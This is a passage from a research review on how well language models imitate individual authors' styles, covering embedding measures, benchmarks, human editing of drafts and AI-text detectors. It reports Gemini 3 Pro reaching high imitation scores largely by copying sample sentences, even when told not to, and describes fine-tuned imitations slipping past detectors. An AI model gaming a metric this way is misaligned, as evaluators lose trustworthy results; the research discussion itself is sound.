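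| Reddit posts | 68% → 53% | 35% → 17% | 72% → 69% |
| Blog posts | 19% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 83% → 83% |

Many of the same-topic scores are about as low as the scores without samples, although the comparison is rough because the follow-up used fewer authors and a different mix of models. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the style-model scores barely changed. They should have fallen too if the imitations had really lost half their resemblance to the author.

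The finding is still evidence against the standard method of retrieving relevant texts, even though such texts raised word overlap in LaMP. Someone who cares more about sounding like themselves might do better with samples on various subjects.

Two other changes helped on some tests and hurt on others. Using samples about as long as the new text raised the share of Reddit imitations that GPTZero classed as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered the share closer to the right style model from 72% to 57%. Giving the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, made its continuation more likely to pass as human in all four genres, but lowered the verification score for emails from 95% to 91%. Tuning a prompt to improve one measure could easily make the imitation worse on another.

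### What newer models can do

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, which is old for this field. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) is the closest repetition with newer ones. It tested GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model saw three of a reviewer's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product, so it couldn't score well just by covering the right subject.

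Gupta and Ishihara measured the distance between LUAR embeddings and counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated pairs of reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors. They had chosen the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144, so any two genuine reviews by one of them met this threshold. Claude Opus succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 1.5%. DeepSeek and both GPT models never succeeded.

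Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Across the 100 authors, its reviews contained about 700 sentences that matched the samples exactly. The researchers found 58 such matches when they compared each person's own reviews with one another. Gemini also turned one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". A more detailed prompt that forbade copying made little difference.

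The other models mostly had the opposite problem, and reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. People probably repeat their favourite expressions much more than they realise, so a good imitation of Tom should repeat his about as often as he does. Zeng and Nini similarly found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than human text, which partly explains why the verification methods detected them.

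Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that reviewer's own texts were more similar to one another. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Since Gupta and Ishihara had picked the most consistent reviewers they could find, success rates would probably be even lower for ordinary reviewers.

### Editing the draft by hand

If a model can't match someone's style, the person could edit a generic draft themselves. Baumler and colleagues tested this idea with 81 people, who each chose six of eight writing tasks, such as a condolence letter or a speech. Participants wrote two texts alone. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves. The details were invented to protect people's privacy.

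Participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own style and away from the model's. The drafts moved further towards the editor's unaided writing than towards other people's. If participants had only made the text sound generically human, it should have moved towards everyone's writing about equally.

One participant changed "behavior" to "behaviour" in an apology letter and added regret for "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" These edits raised the letter's similarity to their unaided writing by 0.20, on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. Another participant lightly edited some wedding vows, replacing "quick wit" with "love", and the similarity fell by 0.03. Other people swapped "cozy" for "comfortable" or "assistance" for "help". Changes that broke the rules of standard English, including possible typos, also brought texts closer to their editors'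 style.

Even so, the edited texts stayed closer to AI-generated text than to the writer's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. People may miss phrases in a draft that they wouldn't use themselves. If a draft for Nadia began "I hope this message finds you well. The council will be voting on Thursday on whether to extend the library's opening hours", she might replace the greeting and add an exclamation mark, but she probably wouldn't notice that she would never write "will be voting on Thursday on whether to extend".

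The participants saw no such gap. Their ratings of how well each text captured their style correlated only weakly with LUAR's measurements (0.24). Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook traces of the model's style, or that LUAR may count features people don't regard as part of their style. Both could be true, and the study can't separate them. It may also underestimate how closely the edited texts match participants' own style, because it compares those texts with only two unaided ones, written for different tasks.

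Showing the letters to people who know the writer would be a more useful test. Nobody received these apologies or heard these vows, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a friend would notice. The writers themselves were comfortable with the process. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unedited. But the analysis left out anyone who had never edited a draft, so the group using drafts unedited may be larger in real life.

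Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, reanalysed the data, with AI agents doing most of the work in about three hours. All seven main results held up, though some of the effects changed in size (for example, from 1.43 to 1.07). They then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the same texts from scratch, giving them each participant's list of details and one of the two texts the participant had written alone. They withheld the second of those texts and measured how similar all the other texts were to it.

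| Text | Average similarity to the hidden text |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.50 |
| The draft after the participant's edits | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, shown one sample | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5, shown one sample | 0.65 |
| The participant's other unaided text | 0.70 |

By this measure, a single writing sample helped far more than a person's editing. The models' texts beat the edited drafts on 77% and 79% of the tasks. Copying doesn't explain this result, because the texts shared little wording with the sample.

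This result looks much better than what Gupta and Ishihara found. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the standard was also easier. Maier and colleagues measured how far a model could move from a generic AI draft towards the author's own writing. GPT-5.5 covered about three quarters of that distance, but a text can do that and still fail a verification test. The verification thresholds can't be applied here either, because two genuine texts by the same participant were, on average, too far apart to meet the threshold for Amazon reviews.

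The obvious next step for someone like Nadia is to give the model a sample and then edit what it writes, but neither study tested this combination. Maier and colleagues also didn't ask the participants whether the new texts sounded like them, so the higher scores may not reflect anything the writers would care about.

### Does everyone end up writing the same way?

When many people start from drafts by the same model and leave part of its style in place, their writing should become more alike. Baumler and colleagues found that edited texts by different people resembled each other more than their unaided texts did, but less than the raw AI drafts did. A participant's edited text was also more similar to other people's edited texts than to the participant's own unaided writing.

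Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and tracked the variance of the scores, which is high when some people write simply and others elaborately.

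The variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, though in the abstracts it had already been falling. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but it is weak evidence on its own. More AI-written text also predicted lower variance in later months for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. Many other things changed in those years, so the trend can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

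Sourati and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance in complexity usually fell, by 21–50%. It rose when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though not significantly.

Polishing also made it harder to infer authors' traits from their writing. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess traits such as age, gender and politics from text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26 after an AI rewrite, barely above the 0.24 for random guessing. The score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, against 0.49 for random guessing. When the programs guessed wrong, they more often took authors to be older, male or Democrats.

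This partly protects people who don't want strangers guessing their politics from their posts. It could also mislead anyone who tailors arguments to a reader based on that reader's writing, because a Republican who polishes her posts with AI may be mistaken for a Democrat.

These results apply to AI help without style personalisation. The models were old, and the prompts asked for things like clarity or correct grammar, never for the writer's own style. A model that copied each person well would presumably preserve more of the variety. But Gupta and Ishihara's models still had recognisable styles of their own when imitating 100 different people. A simple program that used only the words in a review correctly identified its source, either a human or one of the six models, 87% of the time. Personalisation therefore seems likely to reduce the uniformity without removing it.

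### Whose text it feels like

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied whether personalised suggestions help people feel that a text is theirs. Their 176 participants wrote a work email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. Suggestions appeared only on request and were at most one sentence long. Half of the participants also supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o condensed each sample into five characteristics, such as tone and sentence structure, and used them to guide its suggestions.

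After each task, participants answered four questions about how much they felt that they owned the text, were responsible for it and were connected to it. On the 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Participants found writing with AI easier, by about 0.9 points on another 7-point scale. Calling the assistant Emma and presenting it as a coach did little to preserve their sense of ownership.

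The comparison with the email is imperfect because the tasks were different. Someone might feel less attached to a proposal for a software feature than to an email even without any AI. The effect of personalisation is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned people to it at random. It raised ownership by 0.43 points, about half of the drop.

Better suggestions may not fully explain the result, because only the personalised group gave a sample of their writing, and doing so could have made them feel more involved regardless of how the model used it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon cite earlier work in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted text when they had to write longer prompts. To rule this out, an experiment would need to collect a sample from everyone but personalise the suggestions for only half.

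The drafts give some support to the idea that matching a person's style matters. Without personalisation, cover letters were full of phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", which sometimes sounded more confident than the sentences around them. Personalised suggestions were closer to the person's usual formality and rhythm.

Personalisation also led people to accept more of the model's text. In the assisted tasks, roughly 30% of the final words came from suggestions, and personalisation added about five percentage points. This is mostly good for a cover letter, since people used more of the help and still felt that the letter was theirs. It is less reassuring if the suggestions carry an opinion, because people might accept a thought because it sounds like their own, as Chaudhary and Penn feared. But the suggestions in this study were for routine business writing,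 and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's views changed.

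## PersonalBench: measuring whether the text resembles its author

Judging whether an imitation resembles Tom's writing is easier if we know how similar Tom's own texts are to each other and to a stranger's. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) measured both for 50 bloggers and then had a language model imitate them. The imitations resembled their targets less than the bloggers resembled one another. The main measure was LUAR, so how bad this result is depends on what LUAR responds to.

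### How LUAR is trained

In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained LUAR on Reddit comments by a million people, each of whom had written at least 100. The model turns a collection of someone's texts into 512 numbers. The researchers decided which collections should get similar numbers, but not what any of the numbers should measure.

Each training step uses 256 collections, two by each of 128 people. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to pull the two collections by the same person together and push collections by different people apart. For each collection, it calculates

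share = exp(s₁ / 0.01) / Σ exp(s / 0.01)

Here s₁ is the similarity to the same person's other collection, and the sum runs over the similarities to all 255 other collections. Training pushes the share towards 1. Dividing the similarities by 0.01 magnifies small differences between them. Suppose one of Tom's collections has a similarity of 0.76 to his other one and 0.74 to one of Nadia's, and the rest are too low to matter. The share is then e⁷⁶ / (e⁷⁶ + e⁷⁴), or 0.88. If training raises the similarity between Tom's two collections to 0.78, the share becomes 0.98.

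Rivera Soto and colleagues found that training a model on Reddit carried over better to other kinds of text than training on Amazon reviews or fan fiction. They think this is partly because Reddit users write about many subjects, so a model can't reliably match a user's posts by subject alone. When they used the Reddit model to find a reviewer's other Amazon reviews, the right person was in the top eight 69% of the time, compared with 83% for a model trained on Amazon. For fan fiction, the Reddit model's figure was 42%. They concluded that such models do not, in general, carry over to every kind of text.

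Subject matter probably still affects the scores. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) attributes the success of such embeddings largely to style, but leaves open how much subject matter contributes. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models and found that LUAR was the best at retrieving texts by the same author. On a small task of this kind, it ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. But LUAR scored about 20 out of 100 on tests of matching texts by style, some of which include a decoy on the same subject. StyleDistance, another embedding, scored 44 on these tests.

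To compare two texts, a program calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This is the dot product divided by the lengths of both:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose embeddings had only four numbers, and the program gave Tom's emails (4, 0, 3, 0), his forum posts (3, 0, 4, 0) and Nadia's emails (4, 0, 0, 3). Each has length 5. Tom's emails and forum posts have a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4) / 25, or 0.96. Tom's emails and Nadia's have a similarity of (4×4) / 25, or 0.64.

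### Fifty bloggers and a thousand texts

Sawant chose bloggers who had each written at least 250 posts between 1999 and 2004. For five posts by each blogger, a model wrote a neutral summary of the content. Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, then wrote new posts from the summaries in four ways:

- with no information about the blogger, as a control
- with five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style
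- with a style profile based on up to ten posts, but no actual posts
- with some of the blogger's posts, posts by three other people labelled as styles to avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length

That made 1,000 texts. Sawant (2026) had already reported the same experiment in a workshop paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. The papers differ on whether the second method included an instruction to match the style, but the prompt printed in the later paper contains one.

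Sawant first checked that LUAR could tell real bloggers apart, measuring this by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair of texts by the same author scores higher than a randomly chosen pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 on single blog posts, which averaged about 200 words. It rose to 0.96 with five posts pooled on each side of a pair, so Sawant pooled five texts for the main results.

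Posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, which serves as the ceiling, and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626, the floor. The model's texts scored 0.484 without personalisation, 0.494 with the contrasting bloggers, 0.502 with the profile and 0.508 with five sample posts, all below the floor. The sample posts closed only about 9% of the gap between the unpersonalised text and the ceiling.

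### How an imitation can adapt and still fail

The model did write differently for different bloggers. Texts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for texts imitating different bloggers, and LUAR separated the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.918. But when Sawant compared the generated texts with real posts, their similarity was 0.497 to the target blogger's posts and 0.459 to other bloggers' posts, and the AUC fell to 0.632.

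The four-number example shows how both results are possible. Suppose an imitation of Tom has the embedding (3, 6, 2, 0) and an imitation of Nadia has (3, 6, 0, 2). The second number stands for habits that the model has and people mostly don't, and the third and fourth stand for Tom's and Nadia's own habits. (Single numbers in a real embedding have no such clear meaning.) Both imitations have length 7.

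| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Tom and Nadia | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| The two imitations | 45/49 = 0.92 |
| Tom and the imitation of Tom | 18/35 = 0.51 |
| Tom and the imitation of Nadia | 12/35 = 0.34 |

The imitation of Tom is closer to him than the imitation of Nadia is, so the model has picked up something of his style. But both imitations share the 6, which makes them far more like each other than like either person. Tom's writing is closer to Nadia's than to the imitation of him.

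The AUC of 0.918 probably overstates how much style the model picked up. All four methods used the same five summaries for each blogger, so the texts generated for each blogger also shared subjects. If one blogger wrote about baseball and another about church, LUAR might separate even the unpersonalised texts by subject.

### When the prompt contains the answer

An experimenter has to tell the model what to write about, and an easy way is to give it the first sentence of the real post. But if that sentence is "got this torch for walking the dog", it already shows Tom's lower case and his missing "I", so the model can copy both without any other samples of his writing.

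Sawant measured this leak by having a second model, GLM-4 32B, judge whether a generated text and a real post could be by the same person. The judge accepted 50% of the texts written without personalisation when the prompts contained first sentences, and 22% when they contained neutral summaries.

The leak also changed which method seemed better. On a checklist of the blogger's habits, texts based on sample posts scored 0.080 lower than unpersonalised texts when the prompts leaked, and 0.049 higher when they didn't. Anyone who had used only the leaking prompts might have concluded that showing a model someone's writing makes it worse at imitating them.

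Summaries leave out the author's layout as well as the wording. One blogger marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier, introduced as a "Journey Inside My Mind". The model was given a summary of this and asked for a post of two to three paragraphs. Working from the profile, it opened with "Cheers!!!" and wrote about how time flies. The exclamation marks were at least an attempt at the blogger's informal tone, but the request for paragraphs ruled out a list. Sawant acknowledges that differences in format may have widened the gap between real and generated text.

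### A judge that preferred the imitation

For the checklist, the judge read ten of a blogger's posts and wrote five yes-or-no questions about their style, such as whether the text uses sentence fragments. It then checked each new text against these questions. The table compares the results with those from LUAR and from a simple measure of how similarly two sets of texts use 60 function words.

| Text | LUAR | Habits matched | Judged "same author" | Function words |
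|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Five sample posts | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrast with other bloggers | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| The blogger's own posts | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| Another blogger's posts | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

Imitations based on a profile matched 54% of the blogger's supposed habits, while the blogger's own posts matched only 43%. Sawant attributes this to the test being circular. A model writes a profile by reading someone's posts and listing what stands out, and the judge wrote its checklist in much the same way. The profile then led the generating model to put those features into every text, which is more consistent than real people are. Tom might end half his reviews with a reason starting with "cos", but an imitator with a profile could do it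 every time and score higher than he does.

Sawant chose a judge from a different company than the generating model so that the judge wouldn't favour its own writing. That doesn't solve this problem, because models from different companies can still detect the same obvious features.

The checklists also changed from one run to the next. Sawant had the judge write three checklists for each of ten bloggers, and the average overlap between checklists for the same blogger was 0.22, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of five habits with two in common would score 0.25.

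The "same author" question worked little better. The judge accepted only 30% of the bloggers' own posts, compared with 36% of one kind of imitation. It also accepted 22% of unpersonalised AI texts but only 7% of posts by other bloggers. The most likely reason is that an AI text had the same subject as the real post beside it, while a post by another blogger usually didn't. The prompt told the judge to ignore topic, but the judge may not have been able to.

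The generated texts were about as close to the blogger's use of function words as the blogger's own posts were. Sawant suggests that language models use these words in average proportions, which are fairly close to everyone's.

The profile did best on the checklist and on function words, while the contrast with other bloggers did best on the "same author" question. LUAR showed no clear winner. Across the 1,000 texts, the correlations between LUAR, the checklist and function words were between 0.01 and 0.07. Sawant concludes that they measure different things, which may be true, but measures with a lot of random error correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. LUAR is much less reliable on single posts, and the checklists varied from run to run.

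### Does the gap disappear with better models?

Sawant ran a compressed version of Qwen on a single Apple computer, which is far from the best a language model can do. A smaller repetition with GLM-4 generating the text gave scores from 0.417 to 0.576, which were still below the floor but varied more between methods.

Gupta and Ishihara tested how well larger models imitate Amazon reviewers. They reported distances, which can be subtracted from 1 to get similarities. Reviews by different people had an average similarity of 0.63, almost the same as for Sawant's bloggers, while two reviews by the same person scored 0.80. Grok, DeepSeek and the two GPT models scored between 0.51 and 0.55 against the reviewers they were imitating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.62, about the same as a different human reviewer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.70, largely by copying sentences.

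So the gap also appears in larger models, but prompting can narrow it. In the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, a single writing sample took GPT-5.5 most of the way from a generic draft to the author's own writing. Sawant argues that closing the gap probably requires training the model further. That may be the most reliable way, but an experiment with two 32-billion-weight models can't rule out that a better model could close the gap from a prompt.

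The age of the blogs may also have made the imitations look worse. Two strangers who blogged in 2003 share the habits of that period and type of website, which makes their writing more similar. Nothing prompts a model without samples to write as people did in 2003. Wang lists platform and period among the differences that make authors harder to identify, and Sawant's comparison between real and generated text may have involved both differences.

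### Failed style or machine origin?

A low LUAR score could also mean that the text looks machine-written, even if it copies the person well. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) found that the same kind of embedding, trained on Reddit comments to tell people apart, also distinguished human writing from AI text. It did so even when the researchers asked Llama-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write Amazon reviews in the style of a particular reviewer.

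Sawant gives three reasons to doubt that LUAR only detects whether a text is machine-written. It could identify which blogger a generated text was meant to imitate, it separated Qwen's texts from GLM-4's, and it scored GLM-4's texts noticeably differently depending on the prompting method. LUAR therefore responds to more than machine origin, but machine origin may still affect its scores. Qwen's and GLM-4's texts had an average similarity of 0.753 to each other but only 0.45–0.49 to human posts, which suggests that the two models' texts share stylistic features that human writing lacks.

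Subtracting a text's similarity to other people from its similarity to its target can reduce this effect. The difference is 0.756 − 0.626, or 0.130, for human posts and 0.497 − 0.459, or 0.038, for generated texts. Habits common to all machine text should lower both scores for the generated texts, so they should mostly cancel out. By this rough calculation, the generated texts had a little under a third of the resemblance that sets a blogger's own posts apart from a stranger's, and some of that may come from subject matter.

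Zeng and Nini's forensic study is a useful check because it tested GPT-4o's imitations with six verification methods, only some of which work like LUAR. It also controlled for subject better, because every imitation within a genre was a rewrite of the same source text. However, some of the source author's wording may have survived the rewriting and counted against the imitations.

Zeng and Nini reported the results as likelihood ratios, which forensic experts use to express the strength of evidence. A ratio of 10 means the result is ten times as probable if the target wrote the text as it is if someone else did, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that someone else wrote it. The evidence that the target had not written the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. One method, AdHominem, often gave ratios close to 1, which favour neither explanation.

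More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help. The simplest prompt was a one-sentence instruction with the target author's texts. In the most elaborate method, GPT-4o wrote three plans, voted on them, wrote five versions from the winning plan and voted on those.

On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations than for real emails by other people. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have correctly rejected 59% or less of the real emails, which is a poor result. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar model, STAR, were partly detecting AI text.

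Two other methods, LambdaG and the ranking-based impostors method, gave the opposite result. They worked on texts in which the researchers had replaced most content words with their parts of speech, leaving mainly grammar, function words and punctuation. Both methods wrongly accepted imitations slightly more often than texts by other people. By this measure, the imitations seem to have been slightly closer to the target author's writing than other people's texts were, though still rarely close enough to be accepted.

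Sawant's most striking result, that an imitation resembles the target's writing less than a stranger's writing does, therefore seems to depend partly on the choice of LUAR. The more modest conclusion, that prompted imitations usually fail to pass as the target's writing, is better supported because it holds across quite different methods.

### What a sound evaluation needs

A better experiment would have many people write about the same subjects, then have models write about those subjects in each person's style. The models would see samples of that person's writing on other subjects, and their instructions would contain none of the wording they were supposed to reproduce. Researchers could then compare an imitation of Tom on library hours with what Tom and Nadia each wrote about library hours. The human texts would provide a floor and a ceiling for resemblance in the same genre, length and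 period, and a comparison with unpersonalised AI text would show how much the samples had helped.

The researchers would also need to check for copied sentences like Gemini's.

No single measure is enough. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti found that none of their 40 models was best at everything. Jangra and colleagues tested combinations of measures on three tasks, including telling two human authors apart and telling personalised from unpersonalised AI text. A majority vote among three word-overlap measures and two style embeddings was right 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 73.3% for the best single measure among them. The best vote that included GPT-4.1, a strong judge, was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 alone.

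Researchers who use a language model as a judge should first test it on human texts whose authors they know. In Jangra and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 chose the correct author from two humans 81% of the time, while Qwen 3 32B did so only 61% of the time. Qwen's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, on personalised and unpersonalised AI text. Researchers should also include at least one measure that was not used to produce the imitations, because otherwise a method can score well by optimising for the measures used to judge it.

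The evaluation should also include human readers, ideally people who know the writer. Neither Sawant nor Zeng and Nini used human readers. Each text would need more than one reader, because the annotators in Jangra and colleagues' study agreed about style only 64% of the time.

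## Training a model on one author's complete works

When AI models are prompted to imitate a person's writing, the results rarely pass as that person's, and Sawant argued that better imitation would probably take further training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people compare imitations of well-known authors by AI models and by trained human writers. Expert readers preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI imitations when a model had been trained on the author's complete works.

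### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt influences the model only while it is in the input. If Nadia pastes in five emails, the weights stay the same, and the model's existing habits still affect every sentence. That is probably one reason Sawant's imitations of different bloggers resembled each other so much.

Training goes through the author's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the author's token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the author's token. Suppose Tom's review says "4 stars cos it was a tenner". If the model gives "cos" a probability of 0.01 after "4 stars", the loss is 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7.

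The model can learn a habit that nobody has noticed. In training, every "but" that Tom wrote or left out shifts the weights slightly, whereas a style profile won't record how often he uses the word. The drawback is that the model also learns anything else that is predictable about his texts, including their subjects.

### Low-rank adapters

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power and produces a full-size copy of the model for each person. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a less demanding method that most studies of ordinary users now use. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter.

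Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The rank, r, is usually small, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. Only A and B change during training.

With a rank of 1, B could be the column (2, 0, 1) and A the row (1, 3, 0). Their product is a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (2, 6, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so six numbers determine all nine entries. This limits the changes the adapter can make to W, because every row of the product has to be a multiple of A.

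The larger the matrix, the more an adapter reduces the number of weights to train. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports that the method can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

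A company can therefore store one copy of the model and add Nadia's adapter when she writes and Tom's when he does.

### Fifty authors and 28 human rivals

The 50 authors imitated in Chakrabarty and colleagues' contest included the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, bestsellers such as Margaret Atwood, and newer writers such as Tony Tulathimutte. Nearly all of the 28 human competitors came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Three of them imitated each author, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style by literature PhD students, and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they wrote their own version. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

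The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, divided them into passages of 250–650 words, had a model describe what happens in each passage, and trained GPT-4o to write the passage from the description. Since the description supplies the events, this should push the model towards learning how the author tells them. The researchers kept the contest passages out of the training data.

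Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge writing quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

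### From 0.16 to 8.16

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74/26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human text are 26/74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 8.1. A ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI text more often than the human text, and a ratio below 1 means they chose it less often.

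These odds ratios make preferences look larger than they are. With a ratio of 8, readers choose the AI text almost three times as often as the human one. The table therefore also gives the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI text. The shares for the fine-tuned model are the paper's own estimates, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
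|---|---|---|
| Experts, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The reversal on style among experts is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.16 runs from 4.69 to 14.2, or about 68% to 79% of comparisons. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model on quality is less certain, and could be as low as 52% of comparisons.

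General readers already preferred the quality of the prompted texts to that of the human ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave in the same contest. The 131 lay readers mostly praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular sentences. General readers also often disagreed with each other. In the larger study, their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average preference is clear, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

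Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the experts changed their preference because fine-tuning removes the quirks of AI prose, especially clichés. That fits what experts say they dislike, but the statistics only partly support it. Experts tended to reject prompted texts that a detector scored as more machine-written, but clichés accounted for just 16% of that tendency.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which texts AI had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise.

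### What the contest does and doesn't compare

The human writers had 20 excerpts to learn from, while the fine-tuned models were trained on each author's complete works. A novelist who spent a month reading Haruki Murakami's 22 books might have produced a better imitation. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than skilled writers working from a brief, but nobody compared the models with the original authors writing in their own styles.

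Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt. The AI text won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, so the overall pattern is well supported, but one excerpt is weak evidence about any individual author. Before readers judged the texts, the researchers replaced any that copied the author's wording or left out required content, and had GPT-4o correct errors and inconsistencies. The models' first attempts might have done a little worse.

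Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the $81 buys raw text, which someone would still have to plan, assemble and edit into a novel. Still, the cost would rarely stop anyone who had the books. The researchers were considering copyright disputes, where cheap competition matters even though copyright doesn't protect style itself.

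Across all 30 authors, the researchers found almost no relationship between the amount of text they had and readers' preferences. They had two books by Tulathimutte, for example, and 22 by Murakami. More text may have made little difference partly because the model went through the works of Murakami and three other authors with a lot of text only once, and everyone else's three times. The finding also applies only to authors with about two books or more.

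### What happens to detectors

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that detectors become unreliable on personalised text. It tested seven detectors that look for statistical signs of machine writing, using AUC to measure how reliably each one rated AI texts as more machine-like than human ones. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The average across detectors was between 0.68 and 0.87 on general text, depending on the model that had written it, but between 0.32 and 0.49 on imitations of classic authors by models trained on their books. The detectors therefore more often rated the human passage as the more machine-like one on these imitations. The average ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 for blog posts imitated through prompting.

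Gao and colleagues attribute this to a reversal in the features that detectors rely on. AI writing was more generic than human writing in general text, but in personalised text the imitations were more typical of the personalised material than the human originals were. Sawant's profile-based imitations of bloggers were similarly exaggerated. If a detector treats distinctive writing as a sign of a human author, it will rate an exaggerated imitation as more human than the author's own writing.

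This could harm honest writers as well as readers, because a teacher or moderator who relied on such a detector could accuse the real author and clear the imitation. Gao and colleagues focused on detectors that need no training examples, so other kinds may fail differently. Still, a low score is poor evidence that a person wrote something.

### From two novels to a few hundred emails

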